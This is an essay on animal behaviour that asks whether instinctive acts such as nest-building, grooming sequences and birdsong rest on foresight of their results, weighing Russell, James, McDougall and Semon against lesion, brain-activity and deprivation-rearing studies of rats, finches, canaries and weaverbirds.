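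Rats with damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, can still make the individual grooming movements but cannot properly complete the four phases. Cromwell and Berridge (1996), in *Implementation of Action Sequences by a Neostriatal Site*, mapped the effects of small lesions to find which part of the striatum mattered. According to the review *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, lesions at specific sites in the upper outer part of the striatum changed the order and duration of the movements, or made rats leave some out. Most neurons at these sites seemed to encode the repetition of a complete chain, although the activity of some correlated with particular movements. Removing the whole neocortex or the cerebellum caused only temporary problems with the sequence.

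The lesions alone cannot show that the striatum stores the order, since they might have stopped the feeling of one movement from triggering the next. But rats that cannot feel their faces still groom in order, which makes that explanation less likely. Together, the experiments are good evidence that an innate behaviour can follow a stored sequence.

Berridge and colleagues also studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the striatum. These mice were more likely than normal ones to complete the pattern, and more likely to return to it after a disruption and finish from the appropriate point. Normal mice often ended by licking a paw instead of the flank.

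The mutants were probably not more determined to get clean. After more than 93 per cent of completed chains, the mice went on grooming in a looser order, so finishing a chain did not usually mean that they were clean enough to stop. All the mice were also about twice as likely to start a chain in the laboratory as in their home cages, and Berridge and colleagues suggest stress as a possible reason. To resume an interrupted chain in the right place, a mouse must keep track of where it is in the order, but it need not represent clean fur.

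The grooming pattern lasts only a few seconds, so a nervous system that can keep track of its position in that pattern might still be unable to keep track of four days of nest building. A bird also has less need to keep track, because the half-built nest shows what she has already done.

### Two thousand six hundred feathers

The long-tailed tit builds one of the most elaborate nests of any small bird. Hall, Meddle and Healy (2015), in *From neurons to nests*, describe a dome of moss that the birds bind together with spiders' egg cocoons, using as many as 600. After building most of the dome, they add an outer layer of lichen flakes, which cling to the spider silk in the wall like Velcro. Then they make an entrance hole, complete the roof and line the inside with about 2,600 feathers. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the work into 13 or 14 distinct actions, which the birds must organise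 correctly to build a usable nest.

A stored sequence could ensure that feathers come after lichen, but it is unlikely to contain a separate entry for every feather, and it wouldn't have to. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a short computer program that prints 123, 234, 345 and so on by repeating one simple step inside another. A tit could likewise repeat "fetch a feather and tuck it in".

Something must then end the repetition. The bird might have a fixed quota of trips, or her urge to collect feathers might fade as her hormones change. Or she might stop when the lining reaches a certain softness or depth. An experimenter could compare these possibilities by supplying unusually large feathers. A bird with a quota would bring the usual number and overfill the nest, while one that checked the lining would stop early. If she checks it, she has some standard for the nest as well as an order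 of acts.

### Test, operate, test, exit

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a simple way for a standard to control behaviour, which they called a TOTE unit, for "test, operate, test, exit". Their example was hammering a nail. The carpenter checks whether the nail sticks up (test), hits it if it does (operate), checks again (test), and stops when it is flush with the wood (exit).

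A bird could deal with a thin nest wall in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that her standard thickness is 20 millimetres, the wall is now 14, and each tuft of moss adds two.

1. She tests the wall. It is six millimetres short of the standard, so she adds a tuft.
2. She tests again at 16 millimetres and adds another.
3. She tests at 18 millimetres and adds a third.
4. She tests at 20 millimetres, finds no difference, and leaves the loop for the next job.

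If the tufts were smaller and added one millimetre each, the bird would make six trips instead of three, although nothing in her had changed. If the wind pulled some moss out before the last test, she would replace it. She would not need to measure in millimetres, because she could press her breast against the wall and feel how far it gave.

This loop requires a way of sensing the wall, a standard to compare it with, and an act that usually reduces the difference. A bird controlled by the loop would thicken a wall in the same way even if she had no mate and the nest would never hold an egg. Natural selection could have set the standard without giving her any representation of eggs.

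Even with a standard for the wall, the bird may leave damage unrepaired, because she may never test the wall again once she has left the loop and started on the lining. The experiments on altered nests, described later, bear on how often builders return to an earlier test. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, a unit can also contain smaller units. Hammering includes raising the hammer and bringing it down, and thickening a wall includes collecting moss, which has its own test for whether the bill is full. The units form a hierarchy, as Lashley thought plans did.

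The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt had proposed a related comparison in 1950. In their theory, when the nervous system orders an act, it also forms an expectation of the result, which it then compares with the changes the act produces. A bird tucking in a strand would therefore foresee the next local state, and the expectation could disappear as soon as the strand was in place.

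### When a loop differs from an impulse

James could describe the bird's response to a thin wall without mentioning a standard. A wall that gives too much sets off an impulse to add moss, and a firm wall does not. When there is only one measurement and one kind of correction, his description and the loop predict the same behaviour, and it is hard to see what experiment could distinguish them without looking inside the bird.

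A stored standard is easier to distinguish from a set of separate impulses when a bird has several ways of correcting a mistake. Suppose she adds moss where the nest wall is too thin, removes it where the wall is too thick, and fastens it differently when it keeps slipping. Each correction could still have its own impulse. But if all the corrections led to the same thickness, a single stored standard would explain why. With separate impulses, the shared result would have to be a coincidence or the product of selection on each impulse separately. A standard would be still more plausible if the bird corrected faults that her ancestors were unlikely to have met.

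A standard for a 20-millimetre wall is a small amount of foresight under the definition used here, but it is far from a representation of the nest. A bird might have separate standards for the thickness of the wall, the width of the cup and the softness of the lining without representing how these features fit together.

A template for the whole nest would include the relations between its parts. If an experimenter attached a second well-made cup to the side of a nest, a bird with only separate standards for the parts would have nothing to correct, because each cup would meet them. A bird with a template for the whole might treat the extra cup as a fault, but she might also ignore it because she never inspects that side of the nest. Only a correction would therefore help to distinguish the two birds.

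### Thorpe's argument from the long-tailed tit

The British ethologist W. H. Thorpe thought that a bird that builds like a long-tailed tit must have some conception of what the finished nest should look like. The number of actions the tit uses is not enough to show this, because some of Theraulaz and Bonabeau's simulated builders followed nearly three times as many rules without any representation of a nest.

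A better reason for agreeing with Thorpe is that the tit's materials and nest sites, such as tufts of moss and forks of trees, are never quite alike. If tits repeated a fixed list of movements regardless of their effects, these small differences would add up and their nests would come out in very different shapes. The bird must therefore respond to how the work is going.

But local triggers or separate standards can let a bird respond to how the work is going. The silk in the wall could prompt her to add lichen, and a gap overhead could prompt her to go on with the roof. The variation does not require Thorpe's conclusion, unless "conception" covers a few separate standards. His argument does count against a stored sequence without feedback, which could not cope with irregular twigs and moss.

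Any standards the tit has might be partly learnt. Breen, Guillette and Healy (2016), in *What Can Nest-Building Birds Teach Us?*, conclude from nearly 150 years of data that instinct alone cannot explain nest-building. The best-known case for an inherited template comes from birdsong, and it is relevant to whether a beginner can have foresight.

### McDougall and the pursuit of goals

A bird might have both a sequence and a template and still have no interest in anything beyond the nest. The psychologist William McDougall, however, held that instinct is a striving towards a goal that the animal is at least dimly aware of. He called his theory "hormic", from a Greek word for impulse.

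In *The Hormic Psychology*, McDougall argued that animals inherit tendencies to seek goals, not just tendencies to make movements. His evidence was that all members of a species seek certain foods and kinds of shelter, mates, particular regions at particular seasons, and the welfare of their young, without having to copy others and without having attained these goals before. The route varies a good deal from one occasion to another and experience can change it, but the kind of goal stays the same.

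McDougall also answered a common objection to explaining behaviour by its purpose, that a future event cannot cause a present one. He agreed, but said the cause is the present act of foreseeing the event as possible and as desirable or repugnant, which comes before the behaviour. This report's definition of foresight depends on the same point.

McDougall listed what he called the essential facts of striving. The animal's energy goes into movements that bring it closer to its goal. An awareness of the present situation and of the goal, "however vague", guides these movements. The activity tends to continue until the animal reaches the goal, and then it stops. The animal finds progress pleasant and failure unpleasant.

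Russell's account of the behaviour-cycle already covers most of the facts McDougall lists. An observer can see that the caged cat persists, varies its movements and stops once it has eaten. McDougall also lists the cat's awareness of food on the other side of the door as a fact, but it is an inference from the behaviour, and Russell's account does not require it.

Russell and McDougall also disagreed about what drives the animal. Russell started with discomfort, whereas McDougall thought striving came first and displeasure resulted from thwarting it. He granted that sensations such as a burn can drive action directly, but only by arousing an impulse such as fear. He argued that a man enjoys his dinner because he has an appetite, and that without it there would be no pleasure to pursue. But an appetite could come before the pleasure of eating and still push the animal blindly, so this does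 not show that the animal is aware of its goal.

McDougall had a broader reason for expecting awareness in animals. People often act for results that they foresee, and human behaviour evolved from animal behaviour, so he thought we should interpret the obscure cases in the light of the familiar ones. It would be odd if foresight had appeared in humans with no precursor, but we cannot infer from evolutionary continuity which animals have it or which of their activities it guides. As James pointed out, even people do many things without much thought of the outcome. McDougall also held that wherever there is life there is mind, and he was inclined to treat the single cell as the simplest visible form of mind. If even a cell strives with some awareness, a bird's elaborate behaviour is not special evidence for awareness.

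It would be more useful to test how the animal varies its means. A cat that tries movements at random will usually make several useless ones before it reaches the latch. If an animal in an unfamiliar cage went straight to an indirect route that worked, and did so again in other unfamiliar cages, random variation would be a poor explanation, and some representation of where the route led would be a better one. McDougall's point that animals vary their means does not distinguish these cases.

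McDougall's theory, like Russell's, also leaves unclear where one cycle ends and the next begins. McDougall lists the welfare of the young as a goal, but he also holds that striving ends when the animal attains its goal. By that rule, a bird building a nest may be striving only for the nest, with no expectation of chicks.

### The brain of a nest-building finch

Hall and colleagues looked for the brain activity that goes with nest-building in zebra finches, a species in which the male usually fetches the material while the female stays in or near the nest. They gave pairs 90 minutes to build, then compared their brains with those of finches that had not built. Active neurons can produce a protein called Fos, which peaks between 50 minutes and two hours after the activity. By counting the cells that contain Fos, researchers can estimate which regions were active while the bird moved freely.

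They sampled three regions of the anterior motor pathway, a forebrain circuit that researchers think helps to organise and learn actions. The regions were the anterior ventral mesopallium, the anterior nidopallium and the anterior striatum. In all three, males that had picked up material more often had more Fos-producing cells. Activity in the posterior motor pathway, which probably helps to produce movement of every kind, did not correlate with any building behaviour, so the males' results are unlikely to reflect only how much they moved.

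Picking up material is the first act in the short sequence of fetching and depositing it, so Hall and colleagues suggest that the anterior pathway may help to start sequences of actions. This has some support from pigeons, whose anterior nidopallium is also active when they peck buttons in a learnt order. The finding suggests a general role in ordering actions, whether they lead to a nest or to a food reward.

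The finch results are correlations, and a male that picks up more material also does more of everything else that building involves. So they are weaker evidence about ordering than the rat lesions, which directly changed the order of grooming. They are even weaker evidence about foresight. A count of Fos-producing cells shows roughly how active a region was over many minutes, but not whether a cell was active because the bird was starting the next trip, comparing the nest with a standard or expecting eggs.

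Hall and colleagues also found more activity in builders than in non-builders in several brain regions involved in social and reproductive behaviour, but in most of them it did not rise with the amount of building. They suggest that the activity may reflect the bird's breeding condition, other reproductive behaviour or the sight of the nest. The local-impulse view also implies that the bird's condition and what it sees matter.

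To find foresight in the brain, researchers would need to find activity that varied with the nest a bird was going to build, before the nests themselves differed. For example, among birds building on the same kind of site with the same material, the firing of certain cells on the first day might predict the final width of the cup. Researchers would then have to alter that firing and see whether the width changed.

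## Whether a first performance can rest on foresight

Brain recordings cannot yet show whether a bird building a nest foresees anything, but Russell thought there was a simpler reason to say that a beginner does not. It has never bred before. He wrote that it is "totally impossible" to suppose that prevision of the end inspires the breeding cycle, "at any rate the first time it is performed". Russell did not spell out why the first time should matter, but his reasoning was probably something like this:

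1. An animal can foresee an outcome only if it has experienced outcomes of that kind.
2. A bird that is breeding for the first time has never experienced the outcome of breeding.
3. So foresight of that outcome does not guide its first series of acts.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that foresight requires experience is an old principle of empiricist philosophy, and it fits Russell's view that only experience shows what will end a discomfort. His argument depends heavily on this premise because he conceded that observation cannot strictly prove the absence of foresight. His claim that foresight is impossible in a first performance must therefore rest on the general principle, which might be false.

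### The evidence behind Russell's footnote

Russell supported his sentence about birds by citing two pages of *Die Mneme*, a book on memory and heredity by the German zoologist Richard Semon, in a footnote. In the English translation, the evidence on nests comes straight after a passage about stags that Russell also used.

Semon (1921), in *The Mneme*, called it well known that birds with no experience of a nest build one almost as perfectly as birds that have bred several times. Castrated birds do not build. Normal birds stop when the nest is complete, but they start again if someone removes it, and will do so three or more times. Semon therefore rejected the idea that they stop because their urge to build has run out. A bird that finds an artificial nest before it begins does not build if that nest has roughly the right shape, size and consistency. Otherwise, the bird examines the nest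 and either abandons it and builds another, or takes out the unsuitable parts and adds what is missing. He said that inexperienced bees likewise straighten a half-finished artificial comb that is not vertical.

Semon named no bird species, gave no numbers and cited nobody for these claims. His claims are closer to naturalists' lore than to experimental results, and the rearing experiments described later are better evidence.

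Even if the claims are true, they only partly support Russell. They suggest that a bird can build a nest without having one to remember, which supports the premise that a beginner lacks experience. But a bird that removes some parts and adds others until the nest is typical is making different corrections that lead to the same result. This is a sign of a stored standard, so Russell's own evidence suggests that a beginner may have some representation of the finished nest.

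Semon himself thought that the bird compares the nest with an "engram", his term for the lasting trace that a stimulus leaves in living tissue. In his theory, when a similar situation recurs, the engram becomes active alongside the new perception, and the animal reacts to any mismatch between them. For example, a dog that has chased several stones will run off when its owner only pretends to throw one. After a few such tricks, it waits until it sees the stone leave the hand. Semon thought that a bird facing a badly shaped nest likewise works until the nest matches its engram, which it inherited rather than acquired through experience.

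He doubted that the bird has a clear conscious image of a nest, but he did not think it needed one. A person absorbed in work may pay no attention to someone playing a well-known piece in the next room, yet frown at a wrong note without knowing they had frowned.

Semon's account of how the bird acquired its trace has not lasted. He believed that the experiences of one generation could leave traces in its offspring, an idea that biologists already distrusted in his day. If he were right, foresight would require experience, but ancestors' experience would be enough. Natural selection, however, could give a beginner the same standard for a nest without any inherited memory, just as it can fit the steps of building to one another.

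### Songs that no adult has taught

Birdsong provides the best-known case for a standard of this kind. A young songbird usually learns by copying an adult, its tutor. The ethologist Peter Marler proposed that the young bird uses a template. According to the review *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, Marler saw the template first as a filter that picks out the song of the bird's own species, and then as a guide for the bird's own singing. Once the bird has memorised a tutor's song, that memory guides its voice. A bird that has never heard a tutor relies on an internal model instead.

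Birds that grow up without a tutor still sing, but their songs are abnormal. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* describes these "isolate" songs in zebra finches as more variable than normal ones, with longer, often repeated syllables. The songs are hard to interpret because a partly normal song could come from a rough inherited standard or from the way a finch's brain and vocal organ produce sound.

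Experiments that use isolates as tutors are more informative. Young zebra finches can copy an adult's song extremely accurately. But *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* summarises work by Fehér and colleagues, who found that finches with isolate tutors changed the abnormal features to make them more like normal song. The pupils faithfully copied the number of times a tutor repeated a syllable when that number was normal, and reduced it when it was too high. According to the paper, birds sing normally again after two generations of this.

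Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal finches repeat a syllable up to four times. A pupil whose tutor repeats it three times also sings it three times. A pupil whose tutor repeats it nine times sings it six times, and when that pupil becomes a tutor, its own pupil sings it four times. Neither of these last two pupils has heard a normal song, but each sings a more normal song than its tutor. Random copying errors would be just as likely to make the song less normal, so the pupils must inherit something that favours normal song.

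The birds might not inherit a standard for how a song should sound. Shorter series might just be easier to sing, although the tutors managed the long ones. If ease were the whole explanation, a young bird should not need to hear itself. *Visually-guided compensation of deafening-induced song deterioration* reports that deaf young songbirds never develop the typical song of their species. We would expect this if they had to compare their voices with a standard, but they also can't hear a tutor, so either could explain the result.

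In *Recurrent development of song idiosyncrasy without auditory inputs in the canary*, canaries deafened early in life still developed songs with the structure typical of their species, and each bird had its own version. The birds sang fewer types of syllable than usual, and the sounds were different. A deaf canary cannot compare its song with a standard for sound, so the structure must come from a stored sequence or some other process that doesn't depend on hearing. A bird's first nest could also be typical of its species even if the bird has no template for it.

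The zebra finches are therefore good but not conclusive evidence of an inherited standard. If a young finch does adjust its voice to match one, then by the definition used here it has foresight of a song it has never heard, and the claim that foresight always requires experience is false.

A defender of Russell could reply that the finch only recognises a good song when it happens to produce one. It tries a sound, registers a mismatch, and tries another. It would then have no idea of the song in advance, just as Russell's hungry animal has no idea of the meal. The defender would be using "foresight" more narrowly, to mean an image that comes before the act. Beginners might well lack foresight in that sense but could still inherit standards that determine what they end up making. Russell's claim that each act has only its own impulse would therefore still be in doubt.

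### What chicks prefer at first sight

Domestic chicks can walk soon after they hatch. Experimenters can hatch them in the dark and keep them there until the test, so nothing a chick has seen can explain its choice.

In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed chicks with no prior visual experience animations of a few points of light, placed as if on the body and limbs of a moving animal. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like an animal. Points that moved like a walking cat, a potential predator, attracted them as much as points that moved like a walking hen.

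The review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that inexperienced chicks also prefer patterns arranged like a face, and simple shapes that start to move by themselves or change speed. Two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled versions with the same colours. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that chicks approach a stuffed hen's head, but also a duck's or a polecat's. Another review, *Origins of Knowledge*, describes a proposed mechanism that draws young animals towards those who care for them.

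The chicks seem to inherit something very rough, perhaps little more than "two spots above a third" or "moves like an animal with a backbone". But it can include how things are arranged. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed inexperienced chicks pairs of point-light hens, and the females preferred hens that faced each other to hens that stood back to back. The males had no preference, which the researchers had expected because male chicks are less interested in company.

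These results show that a nervous system can contain information about the world before the animal has seen any of it. The chick is responding to something in front of it, so its behaviour is not an example of foresight. In Schneider's terms, this is an impulse set off by a perception. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that the preference directs the chick towards animals so that it can learn what its own mother looks like.

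A hen might similarly inherit a rough ability to recognise chicks, but she could not sit on eggs in order to get chicks unless she also inherited the expectation that sitting on eggs produces them. A standard for the nest could guide her without such an expectation, because she can compare the nest with the standard on every visit as she builds. She has no chick to compare with anything while she is building or sitting.

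Natural selection could in principle produce a hen that expects her first eggs to hatch. But a hen that simply found eggs irresistible would sit on them just as long, so we have little reason to think that hens evolved this expectation.

### Experience that a beginner may already have

Most wild birds probably have some relevant experience before they first breed. By the time a young red-wing leaves the nest, it has felt the cup around it, had other chicks beside it and watched adults arrive with food. If it remembered this a year later, it would have a learnt model of a finished nest and some idea of what happens in one. In a dense colony, it might also see older females building before it starts. The next section covers experiments on whether birds learn to build from such memories or from watching others.

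But even a bird with a perfect memory of its early life would not remember how a parent built the nest or warmed its egg, because both happened before it hatched. It might know nests and chicks well and still not know that sitting on eggs turns them into chicks.

An animal might also foresee something new by combining things it knows. A child who has never made a bridge can imagine a plank across two boxes because she is familiar with planks and boxes. Similarly, a bird that has never built a nest has still handled stems and perched in forks, and it might anticipate a stem wedged in a fork. Showing that birds do this would need separate evidence. If they do, foresight may require experience only of the parts, and a beginner with that experience could foresee a result it had never met.

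A first performance is also long enough for the bird to learn as it builds. A long-tailed tit bringing the thousandth feather to its first nest has already tucked in 999 others and could have learnt what usually happens when it tucks one in.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is weak against foresight of the next local state. The bird gets relevant experience within minutes of starting, and may already have some from handling food and plants, so the argument applies at most to the first few strands.

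The argument also fails to rule out foresight of the finished nest. A wild bird may remember the nest it grew up in. Careful rearing can prevent that memory, but the bird may still have inherited a standard for the finished nest. If birds reared this way build normal nests, experience of nests cannot be the explanation, so either inherited local rules or an inherited standard must be responsible. The argument cannot decide between these because it rests on the assumption that foresight cannot be inherited.

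The argument is much stronger for the later use of the nest. Before her first clutch hatches, a beginner cannot have learned that her eggs will become chicks, and nothing in the research on chicks or song suggests that birds inherit such knowledge. It is reasonable to conclude that she does not sit on her first eggs in order to have chicks, although the evidence does not justify Russell's phrase "totally impossible". A red-wing that remembers being fed in a nest might vaguely associate nests with young birds, but that would not amount to an expectation about her own eggs.

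A bird building her first nest almost certainly doesn't foresee its biological function, but her inexperience is not the reason. A hen that has raised ten broods presumably knows no more about preserving her species than a beginner does. Russell was considering this function when he denied that the bird acts because she perceives that the whole cycle will help to preserve the species. He was surely right, but he didn't need the qualification about the first time. His denial also leaves open whether the bird has a standard for the nest's cup.

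### James on the second performance

James thought that a hen who lacked foresight of chicks on her first nest, because she had never had any, might be expected to have it on her second. He based this on a general rule that once an animal with a memory has repeated an instinctive act, the act "must cease to be 'blind'". The insect in his example stays blind because she never sees her eggs hatch, so she learns nothing about the result by laying again.

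James thought that an expectation could work against an impulse as well as strengthen it. A rat that has escaped from a trap remembers it, and the memory cancels its impulse to take bait from anything that looks similar.

According to James, an animal can foresee only as much of an end as it has already encountered. One of Schneider's examples, the tailor-bee, illustrates this limit. The bee cuts pieces from rose leaves, joins them into a thimble-shaped case in a hole, fills the case with honey and lays an egg in it. If she has a memory, she could foresee the case from her second one onwards, but she could not foresee the grub unless she had seen an egg hatch. She might therefore have a good idea of the case without knowing its use.

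But James was wrong to say that foresight *must* follow. An animal with a memory does not remember everything that happens to it. To foresee chicks, the hen has to connect the earlier chicks with the eggs she began to sit on about three weeks before they hatched, retain that connection until she nests again, and recall it when she sees the new eggs. The memory also has to affect how she sits to count as foresight. James noted that broody hens will sit where there are no eggs, so the impulse can evidently keep a hen on the nest without help from a sensible expectation.

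Experience can also change what an animal does without giving it an expectation. Russell accepted the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which says that a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation if it leads to satisfaction there, and less firmly if it leads to discomfort. In Russell's example, a caged cat that has once lifted the latch by accident gets out faster the next day, and after several days goes straight to the latch. On Thorndike's account, the sight of the cage has become a stronger trigger for lifting the latch, and the cat need not have stored the fact that the latch leads to food.

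Learning in which success strengthens an act, without any record of what the act leads to, is now called model-free learning. It could explain the behaviour of James's rat, if the pain of the trap has weakened the rat's impulse to take bait. It could also explain why a hen might sit more steadily in her second season.

Russell's example of stags, which he took from Semon, also shows behaviour improving without obvious foresight. Hunters lure stags by imitating the calls of other deer, and the older a stag is, the better the imitation has to be. Semon thought this was because a young animal has heard fewer genuine calls and so has a less precise memory trace of them. He wrote that an old roebuck approaches even an excellent imitation timidly and lurks among the trees. If Semon was right, the buck has learnt how a real deer sounds and need not expect a hunter, which it may never have met.

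James's conclusion about the hen therefore also requires that she remember what came of her first eggs and use that memory when she sits on the next ones. If she does, her expectation should depend on what hatched the first time, and a change in it should change how she sits.

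## What animals build when reared without nests or materials

Semon thought it well known that birds with no experience of a nest build almost as well as experienced birds. Charles Darwin had taken the same view in 1871. He argued that people cannot make a stone hatchet or a canoe at the first attempt just by imitating others, but a bird makes its first nest as well, or nearly as well, as its later ones.

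Alfred Russel Wallace, who had worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, rejected the claim that birds build the nest of their species without ever having seen one. In *The Philosophy of Birds' Nests* (1867), he complained that this was "always assumed without proof". A young bird spends days or weeks in its nest, returns to it while learning to fly, and searches for food among the materials it is made of. Wallace therefore found it unsurprising that the bird could make a similar nest when it needed one. He also thought that people exaggerate the difficulty. The bird starts roughly, adds one twig or fibre at a time and pushes more into the gaps, so even an impressive nest may take little special knowledge.

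Wallace said that birds reared from the egg in cages do not build the characteristic nest of their species, even when given the right materials. He named no species and cited no observer. He also admitted that nobody had properly tested this by releasing a pair of such birds into a netted enclosure and seeing what they built.

He wrote that true instinct would imply "innate ideas of a very definite kind" and would overthrow the philosophy that derives all knowledge from experience. But birds could build well untaught, as Darwin thought, without an innate idea of a nest, since Theraulaz and Bonabeau's simulated builders need no such idea.

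*Nest-Building, Incubation, and Migration* (Lloyd Morgan, 1896) quotes an 1868 letter to Darwin in which the naturalist John Jenner Weir reported evidence from canary breeders. To keep mites down, breeders usually replaced the parents' nest with a felt one, and later changed that for a clean one. Weir had never known canaries reared in felt nests to fail to build a nest when they came to breed. They laid a foundation of moss and lined it with hair, as a wild goldfinch would, although in a box the hair alone would have been enough. The unnecessary foundation suggests that the canaries were following a sequence of steps rather than building what the eggs needed. However, Weir was describing ordinary practice rather than a controlled test, and his canaries may have seen others building.

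Lloyd Morgan's view lay between Darwin's and Wallace's. He thought nest-building may well have an instinctive basis, with individual experience adding the final touches. The way to find out how much instinct and experience each contribute was deprivation rearing, which means raising an animal without a given experience to see what it does.

### Robins, grosbeaks and canaries

At the start of the 20th century, the American ornithologist W. E. D. Scott reared American robins and rose-breasted grosbeaks by hand. According to Breen and colleagues, he gave pairs of robins mud, grasses and rootlets for two years, but the females did not build a normal nest. In the third year he also gave them a circular nest basket, and they built in it. A pair of grosbeaks spent two weeks starting to build and giving up. In the third week Scott provided an artificial nest, and the birds lined it and laid eggs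 in it.

All of Scott's females laid eggs when they had a container to lay in. Sargent (1965), in *The Role of Experience in the Nest Building of the Zebra Finch*, takes this as a sign they were in breeding condition, so a lack of hormones probably does not explain their failure to build. Captivity might explain it, so before attributing the failure to missing experience, we would want to see parent-reared robins build normally in the same quarters.

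The grosbeaks could not build a cup, but they properly lined one that Scott supplied, and this lining is more informative than their failure. James's view predicts it if a finished cup triggers lining and the birds had been unable to complete an earlier step. The idea that the birds have a template for the whole nest predicts it too, because a bare cup would not match the template.

Canaries did better, although accounts of the experiments conflict. Sargent lists the canaries that Verlaine studied in 1934 among birds that built nests typical of their species after being hand-reared without materials. He adds that canaries reared in nests their parents had built made better nests as adults than canaries reared in artificial containers. Breen and colleagues report that the container-reared birds' nests did not resemble those of the others. Early life affected the nests in both accounts, but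 Breen and colleagues describe a much larger effect.

The British ethologist Robert Hinde published a more careful study of canaries in 1958. *The Development of Nest-Building Behavior in a Weaverbird* (Collias and Collias, 1964) reports that three of his females had no access to nest materials from eight days after hatching. When they came into breeding condition, they went through all the movements of building in a nest pan. Given suitable materials for the first time, they quickly built nests that looked as large and tidy as those of experienced birds. They also often pulled at and carried their own feathers or those of their cage-mates.

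Breen and colleagues' summary is less favourable to the canaries. It lists abnormal behaviour, such as carrying material in and out of the nest box and building with plucked feathers, in males that had grown up with no nest material or with half an hour of it a day. "Males" is probably a slip, since female canaries build the nests. The two accounts may otherwise be compatible, because a canary that pulls out feathers and fumbles with her material can still build a tidy cup, and Hinde could have reported both. If so, his females support Darwin on the finished nest, though there were only three of them.

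Thorpe found that serins, small finches closely related to the canary, also built typical nests when reared this way. The South African writer Eugène Marais put weaverbird eggs under canaries and kept the chicks from seeing adult weavers or normal nest materials. He reported that they still wove nests, but he gave almost no details and did not make clear which species he had used.

### How a weaverbird learns to weave

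The male village weaverbird of Africa builds a more complex nest than the canary's cup. He tears long strips from grass or palm leaves and weaves them into a hollow shell with an entrance below. In the wild, first-year males build crude nests with thin ceilings and loose loops sticking out, while adult males build compact ones, so Darwin's "nearly so" overstates how well young males of this species build. But the yearlings are also immature, so comparing wild nests cannot separate the effects of practice and age.

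Collias and Collias compared two groups of young weaverbirds, about 30 in all, from their colony in Los Angeles. They left half with their parents, in aviaries with trees and a regular supply of giant reed grass. They took the rest from the nest at five to seven days old, before their eyes had opened, and reared them by hand without normal nest materials. The hand-reared birds used feathers as a substitute, pinning down a protesting cage-mate's wing with one foot and trying to weave its feathers.

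When the birds were seven to ten months old, the Colliases offered them toothpicks in six colours, ten of each. Four hand-reared males chose green 38 per cent of the time in the first two days, 71 per cent in the next two and 79 per cent in the two after that, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. The preference is useful because fresh leaves are green and dry ones are too brittle to weave. The Colliases warned that many of the feathers the birds had been handling were yellow-green, so the males already had some experience of the colour.

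The hand-reared males also picked up flexible plastic strips more often than stiff ones of the same shape and weight, 427 times against 287. They chose four-inch strips in 44 of 69 choices when the others were one or two inches long, and when the Colliases added eight-inch strips, they chose those in 15 of 17. A novice with these preferences will tend to pick up material he can weave, and he needs no idea of weaving or of a nest to do so.

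Three hand-reared and three parent-reared males survived to almost a year old. The Colliases put the two groups in identical indoor aviaries, each with a guava bush, and hung an opaque cloth between them so that the hand-reared birds could not watch the others. In the first week the hand-reared males did not weave a single stitch, while all the parent-reared males wove well. The Colliases then counted how many of the strips the birds carried were successfully woven, once in August and again after about three months of practice.

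| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-reared males | 62% of 73 strips | 77% of 95 strips |
| Hand-reared males | 26% of 69 strips | 52% of 158 strips |

During those three months, two of the hand-reared males built one nest each, and the parent-reared males built 11 in total. The Colliases saw no obvious difference in quality.

They reported that the gap in weaving was statistically significant in August but not in November. With only three birds on each side, the August result is about as strong as their test could give, and the November result is weak evidence that the hand-reared birds had caught up. The hand-reared birds were still weaving only about half their strips. Rank also made the comparison less precise, because dominant males steal strips from subordinates, and the lowest male in each group wove much less than the others.

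In the Colliases' notes on individual birds, the hand-reared males could already choose a strip, hold it under one foot, work along it with the beak to one end and poke that end at a perch or a wire mesh. But after pushing a strip partly through the mesh, they often pulled it straight out again instead of letting go, or released it before it was through far enough to stay. Some started at one end of a strip and then switched to another place before anything was secure. One male made 36 stitches in five daily one-hour sessions, 21 of them on the last day, and had undone every one by the end of each session. The Colliases called this the "Penelope act", after the wife in the *Odyssey* who unpicks her weaving every night.

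The weaverbirds that unpicked their own weaving lacked control over a strip, but we cannot tell from this whether they also lacked a standard for the nest. A person learning to knit may drop every stitch and still have a very clear idea of a scarf.

The Colliases took one more male from the nest before his eyes opened and reared him at home, out of sight of all other weaverbirds, for more than two years. Unlike the others, he had nest materials from an early age. He wove his first stitch at five and a half months and pulled it out at once. He left a strip in place at six months, fastened one to a perch at seven, made a ring at eleven, and had built a nest of raffia by the age of one. The Colliases saw no difference between his later nests and those of other males his age.

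This male had practised, but he had no one to copy and had never seen a nest, since he was still blind during the few days he spent in his own. His case is the closest these studies came to answering Wallace's challenge, and it goes against Wallace's view that birds remember the nest they grew up in. It is a single case, and he progressed more slowly than two parent-reared males, which had each woven their first strip by about four months, so seeing others may help. But he must have relied on something other than visual memory for the shape of the nest.

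### Rats with nothing to carry

A similar dispute arose over mammals. In 1950 the American psychologist Bernard Riess reported on rats that had been reared with nothing they could pick up. Their food was powder, and their droppings fell through the netting of the cage floor. Riess later mated the females and moved them, shortly before they gave birth, to cages with ordinary nesting material. The rats scattered the material and did not build normal nests. Critics of the idea of instinct took this to show that a rat has to learn to build by carrying things around when it is young.

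The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt replied that the move could have caused the failure. Rats explore a strange cage before doing much else, and he found that experienced rats also put off building there. When he gave material to inexperienced rats in the cages where they had grown up, many built nests. A sheltered corner helped because it gave them a settled place to carry the material.

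His inexperienced rats still built less skilfully than experienced ones. They made the right movements, such as fetching material, heaping it into a rim and patting it down, but sometimes at the wrong moment. A rat might pat the air where a wall should have been while the paper still lay flat beneath her. She could make the patting movement before she could fit it to the state of the nest, much as the weaverbirds could poke a strip into the mesh before they knew when to let go. In a strict stimulus-response chain, patting would begin only after the rim had been raised. An inexperienced rat seems to have loosely connected impulses, and practice teaches her to wait for the right cue.

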